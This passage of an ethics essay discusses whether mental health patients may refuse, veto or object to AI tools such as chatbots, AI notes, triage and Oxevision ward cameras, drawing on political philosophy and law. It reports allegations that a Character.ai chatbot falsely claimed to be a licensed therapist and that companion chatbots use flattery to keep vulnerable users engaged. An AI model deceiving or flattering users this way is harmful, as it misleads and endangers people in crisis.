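Still, knowing more than other people does not entitle anyone to decide for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for experts for this reason. Experts can legitimately have more influence, but only by persuading voters with reasons. The same should apply to people whose expertise comes from experience.

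### Why involvement has often changed little

A minority can influence decisions through persuasion only if its audience can be persuaded. Rose and Beresford (2024), who write as both survivors and researchers, argue in *PPI in psychiatry and the problem of knowledge* that psychiatry has not provided such an audience. Researchers who wanted public money from Britain's health service had to show how they would include patient and public involvement (PPI). On Rose and Beresford's account, the main national programme's chief activity dwindled to writing plain English summaries of research, and the programme eventually closed.

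They blame this partly on hierarchy and money, but above all on a conflict over what counts as knowledge. Survivors wanted fewer side effects, attention to their living conditions and the right to be angry. Psychiatric researchers assumed that illnesses reside in individuals and that experiments reveal which treatments work. The field's ranking of evidence puts reviews and randomised trials at the top and leaves out research that patients help to run. Funders follow this ranking, so patients could comment on a study but could not change its aims. The same could happen on a hospital's AI committee if its patient members may improve a chatbot's wording but may not ask whether the hospital needs one.

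Rose and Beresford offer a history by two participants and do not measure what involvement achieved. Skorburg and colleagues cite reviews that credit involvement with better recruitment and more relevant research. But some of those gains helped researchers carry out studies they had already planned, which is close to what Rose and Beresford complain about. Their criticism of trials is more convincing as a question about who decided to measure depression scores than as a claim that trials cannot show whether a chatbot lowers them.

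They also contrast survivors with the disabled people's movement, which developed its own theory of disability and won direct payments, money for disabled people to spend on support they chose themselves. Survivors worked largely inside the psychiatric system, because some could not leave it and because it had the budgets. For a minority that wants real influence over AI, independent funding may help more than another seat on a committee.

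### Self-government

Some groups claim the right to make a decision regardless of their stake or expertise. Indigenous peoples claim this right over health data. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), under which each nation controls how others collect and use information about its people. The CARE principles, which an international Indigenous network issued in 2019, also include the authority to control data.

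The Havasupai people of Arizona had reason to want such control. Members gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University for work on diabetes, and researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university settled the resulting lawsuit and returned the samples. Removing names from the samples would not have prevented the harm, because the findings described the Havasupai as a people. One member's consent cannot cover a conclusion about all the others. The same problem with consent arises when a developer trains a triage model on a community's records and the resulting model treats membership as a sign of risk.

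One objection to collective control is that each record is still about an individual, who may want to share hers so that future tools work for people like her. This is a real drawback, and an Indigenous nation's government has to answer to its members for it. Another objection, which is easier to answer, is that any group could claim the same authority, including a faith or a hospital's patients. Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the surrounding states existed, and many have governments that members can vote out. Patients at one clinic usually have nothing comparable.

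This authority also covers only a nation's own affairs. A First Nation may keep its records out of a model and keep the model out of clinics it runs, but it has no say over how a distant hospital treats other people.

### Losing every vote

Indigenous peoples also illustrate what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of persistent minorities, groups that lose every vote. The majority may sincerely try to treat such a minority well, but by its own idea of good treatment. On one theory, a society that lets this continue treats the minority as inferiors, so its votes lose at least some of their authority over that minority. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), argues that members of a permanent majority have more power than other voters because they can count on so many people to vote with them. He concludes that political equality sometimes requires unequal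 procedures, such as federalism.

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) disagree. They imagine about two million white voters who always vote for white supremacy and one million black voters who always vote against it. If a single white voter switched sides, he would lose, just as each black voter does, so individually he is hardly more powerful than they are. Ingham and Kolodny compare him with a man who prays for rain only when rain is forecast. It usually rains after the man prays, but he has no power over the weather.

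Everyone in this debate agrees that the black voters have a serious complaint, but not on what it is. Ingham and Kolodny's argument allows that the wrong may lie in the oppressive policies, or in the white majority's power as a group. If the policies are the problem, repeated losses alone are not an injustice, so people who want handwritten appointment cards could lose every vote without being wronged. Refusers have a better claim, because repeated defeats could deprive them of something as important as the chance to talk to a person.

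Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone casts a ballot and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the result. If the indifferent patients abstained, the refusers would have a one in eight chance of winning each vote and about a one in three chance of winning at least one of three. This is fair in one sense, but a win for the refusers could leave the 50 patients without care before a crisis. Limited protection for the refusers would be safer. *When Should the Majority Rule?* similarly argues for strong but minimal limits on majorities, because some limits protect no one's rights and only distort political competition.

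### Who speaks for the minority

Suppose some of the service's patients belong to a close-knit religious community. Its leaders ask the service to keep the chatbot away from members because they believe people should take their troubles to one another. One young member wants the chatbot because the local counsellor knows her parents, and she is afraid anything she tells the counsellor will reach them.

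In 1995 the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished the protections a group seeks against the wider society from the restrictions it places on its own members. He thought liberals should often support such protections but not restrictions on members' basic liberties. The leaders are asking for protection if they want the service to stop enrolling members without asking, but for a restriction if they want it to turn away a member who has chosen the chatbot.

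Susan Moller Okin warned that rights for cultural groups can strengthen the men who tend to lead them, and wanted women, especially young women, to take part in negotiating those rights. Leslie Green, writing about minorities within minorities, thought the freedom to leave was a poor safeguard for unhappy members, because a person who leaves may lose her family and her way of life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a similar point about religious groups, which may use the threat of expulsion to control what members do and believe.

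The leaders have reason to worry that if enough members confide in software, the habit of confiding in one another may die out, and members who valued it will not get it back. They are free to make that case to the young woman. But the service would be wrong to enforce their view by denying an adult patient a safe tool that it offers to everyone else.

A hospital can also give a minority's view too much weight. If it wants a chatbot, it can usually find someone from the community who likes it. Skorburg and colleagues report complaints that institutions choose patient representatives who are unlikely to disagree with them. Rose and Beresford describe interviews with 58 activists and researchers in which the most marginalised groups tended to do the most radical work, while people with precarious university posts felt pressure to conform. Rose and Beresford also insist that only people who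 have been through the psychiatric system may speak for others who have.

That rule excludes impostors, but it cannot settle disagreements among survivors, because some build software and others want none. Survey differences between ethnic groups do not help much either, since every group included people on both sides. A service should find out who chose each representative and who can replace them, and should record disagreement within a group instead of asking it for a single position.

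### Whether the reasons have to be good ones

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would set a minimum level of competence for having a say and treat everyone above it alike, because publicly ranking people's moral judgement would humiliate those near the bottom. A psychiatric diagnosis does not by itself put anyone below that level. The vote of someone who refuses automation should therefore count whatever their reason, but giving it extra weight should depend on the reason, because that requires other people to give something up.

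A patient might refuse AI note-taking because he believes the software can have him detained. If the belief is false, it gives him no special claim on the service's decision about notes, because Scanlon's test depends on what people could reasonably reject, and his objection rests on something that will not happen. His fear is still real, though, and if an honest explanation doesn't remove it, he will suffer during every recorded session. Before calling him mistaken, the service should also check whether staff read the software's summaries when they decide on detention. If they do, his belief is close to the truth, even though the software cannot detain anyone itself.

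A religious refusal is different because evidence is unlikely to settle it. Suppose a patient refuses to use a chatbot because she believes that only a person may hear a confession of guilt. People who don't share her faith can still see why she wants to live by it and respect her refusal for that reason, but they can't be expected to refuse the chatbot themselves because of it. So her belief deserves extra weight in decisions about her own care, but should not count in decisions about theirs.

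A third patient refuses because staff once used her words to justify forcing treatment on her. She may overestimate the risk of this happening again, but her experience is evidence of how the institution uses what patients tell it, which matters to other patients too. Of these refusals, hers is the strongest reason to change the service for everyone, for instance by limiting who can read the notes.

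### Veto, stronger voice or exemption

Of these grounds, only self-government supports a standing veto, and only over a people's own data and services. A large stake does not, because someone on the other side may have a larger one. It comes closest to justifying a veto when patients cannot individually opt out of a tool, such as a camera on a shared ward. If exempting one patient means switching the camera off, a serious enough complaint may justify switching it off. But the service would first have to weigh that complaint against the complaint of a patient whom the camera might save from suicide.

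Experience of the system, a history of mistreatment and repeated defeat in past decisions are reasons to give a minority a stronger voice. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) argues that grave political inequality is objectionable because some people do not have enough of a say, which need not be an equal say. For people who have been through the psychiatric system, enough of a say would have to include helping to choose which questions are considered. Otherwise, their role will be limited to details such as the wording of leaflets. People whom services have neglected, including those who want a chatbot, deserve the same say.

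A large stake in one's own treatment, or a religious conviction about it, supports an exemption. In the invented service, all 100 refusers could therefore opt out of automation in their own care. The 40 general objectors want more than that, but they aren't entitled to refuse automation for other people, so they would have to argue that the tools are bad for the patients who would use them or for care as a whole.

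## Refusing automation in one's own care

An exemption burdens other people less than a veto does, but the burden can still be considerable. A patient who refuses software in her care may only want staff to stop using it. More often she also wants them to do the same job by hand, which takes time they could have spent on somebody else.

### The argument for a right to refuse

*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) describes a right that the two ethicists first defended in 2020. This right, which rests on three grounds, would let patients withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning and insist that physicians do both.

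One ground for refusing is that physicians help patients work out what they want. A doctor who explains a diagnosis has to judge how much this patient can take in, what she would want to know and where she is vulnerable, which is why Ploug and Holm call explaining a moral act. In psychotherapy, such help can be most of what the clinician does. A man who came about his insomnia may realise in the fourth session that he wants to leave his job. Chatbots can now hold that kind of conversation too, though it is still unclear how well they do it. This ground justifies refusing only software that takes the clinician's place in the conversation, since a therapist who lets AI write the notes can still help a patient decide what matters to him.

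Bias and opacity are another reason to refuse. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient whom such a system scores too low cannot tell, and her doctor may not notice either. Doctors are biased too, but a patient can ask a doctor for reasons and argue with the answer. This reason gets weaker as developers find and fix such faults, and it does not justify refusing a system that is demonstrably fairer than the staff.

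The last ground is reasonable concern about what AI will do to society. A patient might fear that doctors will lose their skills, or that health care will come to depend on a few companies, and refuse AI so as not to contribute to this. Ploug and Holm now think this is the best justification, because the right then protects the patient as a citizen with political views. She doesn't have to show that her own care would suffer, but her concern must be rational and meet the standard of public reason, which roughly means that people with other faiths and philosophies could accept it as a reason.

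The patient who declined AI notes because of the environmental impact would probably meet that condition, but the one who believes that only a person may hear a confession of guilt probably would not. A clinic that honoured only the first refusal would be judging its patients' religions, which is outside its role.

One can accept the right without the condition. On this view, patients may refuse automation because people in a free society have different ideas of a good life, and adults are entitled to run their own care by theirs. Nobody at the clinic has to judge their reasons. Medicine already treats refusals of treatment this way. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. This is the better basis for the right, but if patients don't need a reason to refuse, something else has to limit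 what they can demand.

The right to refuse plausibly has three limits. A physician need not go along with a refusal that would cause the patient unnecessary harm or leave only futile treatment. The right also does not apply when honouring it costs too much, or when it would deprive other patients of adequate care. The limit on harm should be read narrowly. If any care worse than the best available counts as harmful, the right will disappear as soon as AI outperforms doctors, which is when people who refuse AI on principle will most need the right.

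### Explanations, consent and second opinions

Ploug and Holm themselves see weaknesses in a right to refuse. A patient who uses it avoids a biased system but does nothing to correct it, and she gives up whatever the system would have done for her. As the benefits of AI grow, more people will waive the right, much as people click through consent forms to get access.

They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from another AI. The second AI would have to be independent, because an unchanged model will repeat its mistake when given the same data. They also argue that patients should be entitled to a fully automated decision when it is likely to turn out better than one involving a person. This would protect patients who want automation from clinicians who don't.

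*The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, a 2025 Royal Society of Medicine commentary by Ploug, Holm and three colleagues, proposes that patients have rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to consent to AI and change their minds later. Patients could also refuse a diagnosis or screening that used public information about them without their agreement, such as a search of their social media posts for signs of depression. Most of these rights help someone who fears error but not someone who objects to machines. A second opinion, for example, may come from another machine. For a patient who rejects automation in a clinic, the important right is consent, and its value depends on what happens after she says no.

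*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. In the pilot survey *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, many respondents thought patients should be free to reject AI even if that was unwise, but one raised the same worry, asking what would happen once software routinely reported on scans and nobody was left who could do it by hand.

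### Declining a service and claiming a substitute

Holm (2024), in slides for a talk in Basel, worded the right as "refuse AI involvement / receive 'human only' care", which combines two different claims. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, call the first negative, because it requires others to refrain from using AI, and the second positive, because it requires staff, time and equipment. They think the negative claim can be strong, especially when privacy or an important decision is at stake, but that hospitals have no general duty to maintain a complete second system without AI.

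A patient's right to refuse a treatment can be much stronger than her claim to an alternative, as in the case of blood transfusions. An adult Jehovah's Witness who is able to make the decision may refuse a transfusion even if she will die without it, and a surgeon who gave her blood anyway would be assaulting her. But her refusal does not oblige anyone to invent a substitute. The hospital should offer any methods it has for operating with less blood loss, and the surgeon may decline to operate if the operation is too dangerous without blood.

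A patient may refuse the chatbot, as a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a transfusion, and the service may reply that it has nothing else to offer this month. But transfusion never replaced something the Witness used to receive, whereas a patient who refuses AI triage is often asking for what the service gave everyone last year, when a clinician spent 15 minutes with each new arrival. The service made that alternative scarce, so it has more responsibility for supplying it than a hospital has for supplying artificial blood. It need not keep every old practice, such as handwritten appointment cards, but it should not be able to remove the alternative to AI triage and then tell patients who refuse AI that no alternative exists.

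Temsah's team leaves room for that. They ask clinicians to find out what the patient objects to, separate the uses that staff can avoid from those built into routine systems, and explain what the alternatives would involve. This is sensible advice for a doctor's daily work, but over several years managers decide which uses are built in. If a trust buys a records system that automatically summarises every file and has no off switch, the purchase makes refusal impracticable. Refusers therefore need protection before the trust signs the contract, while it can still insist on the switch.

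### What 100 refusals cost, and who pays

If the invented service gives human-only care to all 100 people who reject automation, it gives up 200 of the 2,000 clinician hours that the tools could free each year. The table shows what happens as more people refuse, assuming the service shares the freed hours equally among all 1,000 patients.

| Patients who refuse | Clinician hours freed | Extra clinician time per patient |
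|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2 hours |
| 100 | 1,800 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 250 | 1,500 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1 hour |

With 100 refusers, every patient loses 12 minutes a year, which is a small loss for sparing 100 people something they strongly object to. Still, a supporter might ask why she should lose any time at all. The service could instead give the freed hours only to patients who accept the tools. They would get their full two hours each, and refusers would get the care they had before the software, so nobody would lose anything because of another person's refusal.

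This rule seems unfair if a patient who refuses the software becomes suicidal, because she would get no extra time while someone with mild anxiety who uses it would get two hours. Public health services don't normally allocate care by how much each patient has saved them. Doing so would be especially hard to defend here, since some people refuse because of what psychiatric services did to them, and they would get less care as a result of the service's own past conduct. Distributing the hours by need is better. Any hours lost to refusals then come from the patients who need extra time least, whether or not they use the software.

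Patients' needs also determine when refusals take too much staff time from others. Suppose the 50 patients heading for a crisis each need 30 of the freed hours, or 1,500 in all. The service can meet that need with up to 250 refusers. If half of the service's patients refuse, it has 1,000 hours, enough for only 33 of the 50. Human-only care for some patients then deprives others of adequate care, and the right to refuse automation reaches one of its limits.

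Cancelling everyone's exemption in response would be a mistake. Some of the 500 would probably accept one tool but not another, and each partial acceptance would free some hours. The service could also hire staff or ask refusers with non-urgent needs to wait longer. If it still had to choose between refusers, it would then have to consider their reasons and put those with the most at stake first. But when half the patients refuse a tool, the service should also consider whether it bought the wrong one.

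Five refusers would take only ten hours on this arithmetic, but that assumes the service still has someone who can triage a patient unaided. Skills fade without practice, and keeping one clinician in practice for five patients could take much more than ten hours. One remedy is to have the clinicians who check the software's decisions also assess the refusers from scratch. Their checks are also more useful if they can still do the triage themselves.

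### How far "any automation" can reach

Taken literally, a person's demand for no automation at all would rule out most of a modern hospital, including things she may not have thought about, such as the receptionist's computer. Ploug and Holm's right is narrower, covering diagnosis and treatment planning but not AI equipment. Letting the service decide what counts as automation would leave very little she could refuse. It is more useful to consider what she would gain from each refusal and what it would take to honour it.

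A patient who refuses automated booking is easy to accommodate, because the service can let her telephone a person, which takes a few extra minutes. That person will type the appointment into the same software everybody else uses. The patient has no strong claim to stop this, because the software then makes no decisions about her and doesn't replace any human contact she wanted.

Laboratory machines are harder to avoid. Someone who takes lithium for bipolar disorder needs regular blood tests, because an effective dose is not far below a toxic one. An automatic analyser measures the lithium level, and a laboratory may have no safe way to do this by hand, so a patient who refuses the machine may have to give up lithium. She has the right to stop taking it, but she can't require a doctor to prescribe it without monitoring. The right to refuse software that interprets a sample, rather than measuring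 it, is less settled. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that doctors have traditionally decided how to process samples, and that it is unclear whether a patient's right to refuse extends to AI analysis of her slides.

A patient has a much stronger case for refusing a risk score that the clinician never mentions. Suppose software reads her notes and scores her as likely to harm herself, and the psychiatrist sees the score before meeting her. The score may affect whether she goes home that day, but she cannot refuse it because she doesn't know it exists. Telling her afterwards is not enough, because the psychiatrist cannot forget the score. The service has to ask her before the software runs. If she refuses, it can switch off scoring for her file with little effort, though the psychiatrist will need longer to read the notes.

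Finally, the developer may have trained the model on the refuser's old records. Part of her history then helps to sort other patients, even if no software is ever used in her own care again. This may well wrong her, but human-only care would not put it right, because the wrong concerns the use of her data. She needs a say over future uses of her records. Removing one person's influence from an existing model is technically difficult, and demanding that the service stop using the model on others would turn a personal refusal into a general objection.

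*The ménage à trois of healthcare* proposes that patients accept or reject AI separately at each step of their treatment, with the consequences explained each time. This is manageable with three tools, but a large hospital could need dozens of questions, and patients would soon answer them without reading. Hospitals could instead ask only about the steps where AI records what a patient discloses, influences a decision about her or replaces time with a clinician, which would cover most of what refusers worry about. A general "no" should count as a refusal of all of these until someone has discussed them with her.

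### What the law gives a refuser

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, resembles a right to refuse automation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

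In medicine the difficulty is the word "solely". *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) explains that a decision falls outside Article 22 if a human is meaningfully involved, which requires a competent person who can change the outcome. A doctor who looks at a mole and at the software's assessment of it may or may not qualify, depending on how far she defers to the software. A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice helps patients a little. The court held that a credit score sold by the German company SCHUFA could itself be the "decision", because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. By the same reasoning, a triage score that staff nearly always follow might count as a decision too, although no court had applied the ruling to medicine when van Kolfschooten wrote.

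Of the three tools in the invented service, Article 22 might cover AI triage. It would probably not cover AI notes, which make no decisions on their own, or a chatbot that offers breathing exercises. Even where the article applies, it mainly entitles the patient to have a person review the result after the software has already processed her data. Van Kolfschooten stresses that the article gives no right to human care in place of automated care. A patient's older right to refuse interventions on her body doesn't guarantee an alternative either.

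The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes no right to refuse automation. According to van Kolfschooten, the only right it gives individuals affected by AI decisions is a right to an explanation, which does not cover AI medical devices.

Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22, with the change in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. But the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* still restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes health records. A service may not let software alone make a significant decision from such data unless the patient explicitly consents, or unless a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The Act also lets ministers define by regulation what counts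 as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could narrow or widen the protection without a new Act. Some US states have passed their own consent rules for AI in therapy.

### Patients who cannot leave

A patient detained in a psychiatric hospital cannot close the chatbot or stop attending, as an outpatient can. For several years there has been a dispute on English psychiatric wards over Oxevision, an infrared camera and sensor on the bedroom wall that measures pulse and breathing and alerts staff to unusual activity. Staff can view a short video of the patient while it takes a reading. The system automates part of the night checks that nurses otherwise do by walking round and looking in. According to LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* (2026), half of England's mental health trusts have used it.

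Nurses' rounds also intrude, since they can wake a patient repeatedly, and some patients may prefer the camera. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025) reports that staff on two pilot wards thought Oxevision improved patients' sleep and reduced restrictions on them. The manufacturer, LIO (called Oxehealth until 2025), told a public inquiry that the system had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients could have come to serious harm.

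Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* calls the practice blanket, 24-hour surveillance without continuing consent or individual risk assessments. People with experience of psychiatric care lead the campaign. The Camden and Islington trust gave up its pilot in November 2021, after women objected on a ward that included survivors of sexual violence. Oppenheim's *NHS must stop filming mental health patients in bedrooms* (2022) reports that the company offered to modify the system but that the trust expected some patients to remain uncomfortable. In *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), the charity Rethink Mental Illness wanted a review of how wards obtained consent, but did not ask for a ban. It feared that short-staffed hospitals would use the cameras in place of personal care.

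Much of the dispute has been about whether camera monitoring should be on by default. *Ward consent process*, a template for trusts, had the system running from admission. If a patient objected, staff were to record the objection and tell the responsible clinician within 24 hours, and the team would discuss it within 72. A patient who refused on arrival could spend three nights on camera before anyone decided whether to honour her refusal. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, from a trust in northern England, now requires explicit consent before staff switch the system on.

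National guidance has moved in the same direction. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* tells trusts always to seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it, never to apply a technology to a whole ward by default, and never to use one to make up for low staffing. If a patient lacks capacity and nobody can lawfully consent for her, staff must decide in her best interests and seek her consent again if she regains capacity. In its response, the National Survivor User Network (NSUN) called the recommendations vague and light-touch.

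NHS England doesn't clearly say what should happen when a detained patient with capacity says no. *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* (2025), a guide for inspectors at CQC, England's health regulator, tells them to look for consent or a best-interests assessment for other patients. For detained patients, it tells inspectors to check that staff follow the official code of practice and consider patients' views, which is a weaker requirement.

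In *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* (2026), Channel 4 News interviewed an NHS mental health worker who had raised concerns about Oxevision at work and was later detained herself. She said that staff used it although she had refused, and that she dragged her mattress into the shower room to get away from it and slept there, with the water coming on every couple of hours. Oxevision's maker told the programme that it supported explicit consent but that it did not tell hospitals how to use its product.

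The Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths of mental health patients in Essex, considered in 2026 whether to make interim recommendations about the cameras. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, relaying a Guardian report, says the inquiry heard that five patients at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly within two years while the system was monitoring them. One family's 16-year-old daughter had died after staff silenced an alarm. Lawyers for some of the families asked for psychiatric wards nationwide to stop using the system.

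The five deaths and the 1,774 incidents do not establish whether the cameras make patients safer, because wards monitor people who are already at high risk and nobody knows how many of the incidents a nurse on rounds would have caught. A systematic review requested by NHS England found that the wider evidence did not support using surveillance technology to improve safety or care or to cut costs.

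Given that finding, detained patients should generally be able to refuse a camera, even though English law lets clinicians give some psychiatric treatment without consent. Overriding a refusal needs a good reason, and a general hope that the camera will help is not enough when the evidence is this weak. If a patient is at risk of suicide, staff may still insist on checking on her, but she can ask that a person do it. Using a camera despite her refusal might be justified if she has repeatedly hurt herself between checks, provided her team records why and reviews the decision often. Staff should still ask whether she would rather have a nurse sitting in the room.

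Detention also strengthens the positive claim to human care. If an ordinary clinic has no therapist free, the patient can look elsewhere or go without. A hospital that detains a patient takes away both options, so it owes her safe care in a form she can bear and must pay for the night staff this requires. Each camera covers a single bedroom, so the ward can switch hers off and leave the system on for a neighbour who sleeps better with it. Switching it off may not be enough, however. The mother of Sophie Alderman, a patient who killed herself in 2022, told the Lampard Inquiry that the camera had fed her daughter's paranoia. A patient who fears that she is being spied on has little reason to believe a nurse who says the camera is off, so the hospital should cover it or find her a room without one.

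## Objecting to automation for everyone

In the invented case, 40 patients object to using the tools in anyone's care. They want the service to withhold the tools from 700 patients who favour them. Before deciding whether the 40 are right, the service has to decide whether a person's view about other people's care should count at all.

### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets for herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A patient who wants to see a therapist has a personal preference. If she also wants her neighbour to see a therapist instead of the chatbot the neighbour has chosen, she has an external one.

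Dworkin wanted governments to leave external preferences out when they add up what people want. In one of his examples, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and from somebody else's, which Dworkin called double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this counts nobody twice, since the non-swimmer has one preference and the town counts it once. Hart was probably right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin also argued, more convincingly, that adding up preferences is supposed to treat people as equals and stops doing so when someone gets less because others disapprove of her or of how she lives.

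Suppose one patient wants to use the chatbot at night, and another, a stranger who will never see the conversation, wants her not to. If the service gives the two wishes equal weight, they cancel out, and the stranger has as much say as the first patient over whether she uses it. Dworkin's rule prevents this by excluding the stranger's wish. It also excludes kind wishes, such as those of a supporter who doesn't need the chatbot herself but hopes it will help others.

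The rule helps less when people object because they think automation is dangerous or unjust. Campaigners against child labour claimed that the work injured children and that employers had no right to profit from it, which is more than a preference about how other families should spend their days. A service should check claims like these instead of counting the people who make them. It should stop using the chatbot if even one objector has good evidence that it is dangerous, but not merely because forty people object without evidence. For the same reason, Pew's finding that 36% of US adults wanted AI to have no role in mental health support cannot justify a prohibition by itself.

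Asking an objector what would change her mind can clarify her objection. If she would drop it once the chatbot proved safe and the therapists kept their jobs, her objection is about harm. If she would still object, she may simply dislike the idea of people confiding in machines, or she may think that machine care wrongs patients even when it helps them. The second view is also an argument about justice, although no clinical trial could settle it.

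### Harm to vulnerable users

The argument for prohibition that legislators hear most is that chatbots have contributed to deaths. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes a US Senate hearing in September 2025 at which parents testified about two boys, Sewell Setzer III, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), the Setzer family's lawsuit alleges that a chatbot on Character.ai, a site where users talk with invented characters, falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The companies the family sued agreed in January 2026 to settle, so that case will not establish what happened, but deaths like these would justify strict rules if chatbots caused them.

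People who want automated therapy can answer that neither boy was using a product built for therapy; Raine, for example, was using ChatGPT. Woebot's consumer app, which did offer cognitive behavioural therapy through a chatbot, had served about 1.5 million people when the company closed it in 2025. According to the committee's analysis, it closed because of difficulties with federal marketing rules and competition from models like ChatGPT. A ban on therapy chatbots could remove more of the products that clinicians helped to design and leave people with the general ones involved in the lawsuits.

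A ban would also not help people who have no therapist. The same analysis reports that nearly half of US adults with mental health needs face barriers to care, such as cost, stigma and scarcity. In California, nearly a third of residents live in areas with too few providers, according to EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a release from the senator who wanted the restrictions. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that such laws may prematurely deny people a safe and effective treatment. Someone who dies waiting for care is as much a victim as someone a chatbot failed, but her family has no company to sue, and legislators are unlikely to hear about her death.

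Objectors reply that the people most at risk are often the least able to judge the risk. The Los Angeles Times article *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that is presented as an expert in empathy, with a warning in smaller print to treat all its messages as fiction. A lonely 14-year-old, or an adult who is losing touch with reality, may not take in the warning. The bioethicist Jodi Halpern told CalMatters, which produced the article, that companies use tactics such as praise and agreement to keep users there longer because they earn more that way. Consent from a vulnerable user counts for less than consent from someone who has compared her options.

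This is a strong case for protecting children and people in crisis, and legislators can do that without banning chatbots for everyone. New York, for example, requires AI chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not human, look for signs of self-harm and refer users to crisis services. To justify a ban for adults, an objector would have to show that serious harm continues despite safeguards like these and a clinician on call, and that it outweighs the harm of leaving willing users without treatment. The trials so far, which tested supervised chatbots on small numbers of people, do not show that.

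### Whether cheap automation drives out human care

A patient who can opt out of the software still needs the service to have someone available to see her. Suppose a clinician staffs a triage desk for 1,600 hours a year. If all 1,000 patients use the desk, it takes 1.6 hours of staff time per patient. If 900 of them move to software, the desk takes 16 hours for each of the 100 who remain, and a manager who is short of money will be tempted to close it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Each of the 900 may have had a good reason to choose the software, and many may have assumed that the desk would still be there in a crisis.

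An objector who fears this has a personal preference in Dworkin's sense, because she wants human care for herself and other people's choices threaten it. Her objection would therefore count even if we ignored every external preference.

Willing users have a good answer, especially those who cannot afford a therapist. A ban would leave them without help in order to protect an option that only other people can use. Objectors may reply, and may well be right, that stopgaps tend to become permanent, because a government that can point to a chatbot has less reason to train therapists. But withholding the chatbot for this reason uses people who are ill now to put pressure on the government, which might still not hire anyone. A legal duty to keep enough therapists would protect the same option and harm willing users much less.

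Some supporters of prohibition are also protecting jobs. The senator behind California's bill and its supporters said that it should keep licensed professionals from being displaced, and National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) lists protecting providers' jobs among the aims of the Illinois law. Therapists' jobs and patients' access to therapists are connected, but a service could automate its paperwork and shorten the waiting list without cutting staff. It could also move its therapists to supervising chatbots, so that patients would lose human care even though no one lost a job.

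A researcher could test whether automation displaces human care. The best test would compare services that adopt automation with similar services that do not, before and after adoption. The most useful measures would be the hours of human therapy per patient, how long people who decline the software wait for a person, and how often the service grants a request for one. Worse figures after adoption would not be enough to show displacement, because human care can shrink for other reasons. San Diego County plans to close 29 behavioural health programmes because California changed how counties may spend mental health money, according to an article by Deborah Rotenberg in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A researcher who looked only at a county like that might wrongly attribute the closures to chatbots.

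The public evidence falls well short of this. The triage changes that Kaiser's strikers complained about would be a kind of displacement, though largely by simple forms and lower-paid staff. Their union has since told state regulators, who are investigating, that the e-visit recommends care instantly, too quickly for a clinician to be reading the answers. Kaiser told CalMatters that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. Some of the chatbot users in Ueda's survey said they saw professionals less often than before, but displacement is about what services offer rather than what patients choose.

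Nobody has shown whether chatbots reduce the supply of human therapy across a health system. Services hold most of the data needed to find out. Benjamin Eichert, the union's director of public policy, complained to CalMatters that Kaiser had not shared how the e-visit works. A service that wants to automate should have to publish its therapist hours and waiting times, because objectors cannot reasonably be expected to prove a loss that only the service can measure.

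### Whether care by a machine fails to respect the patient

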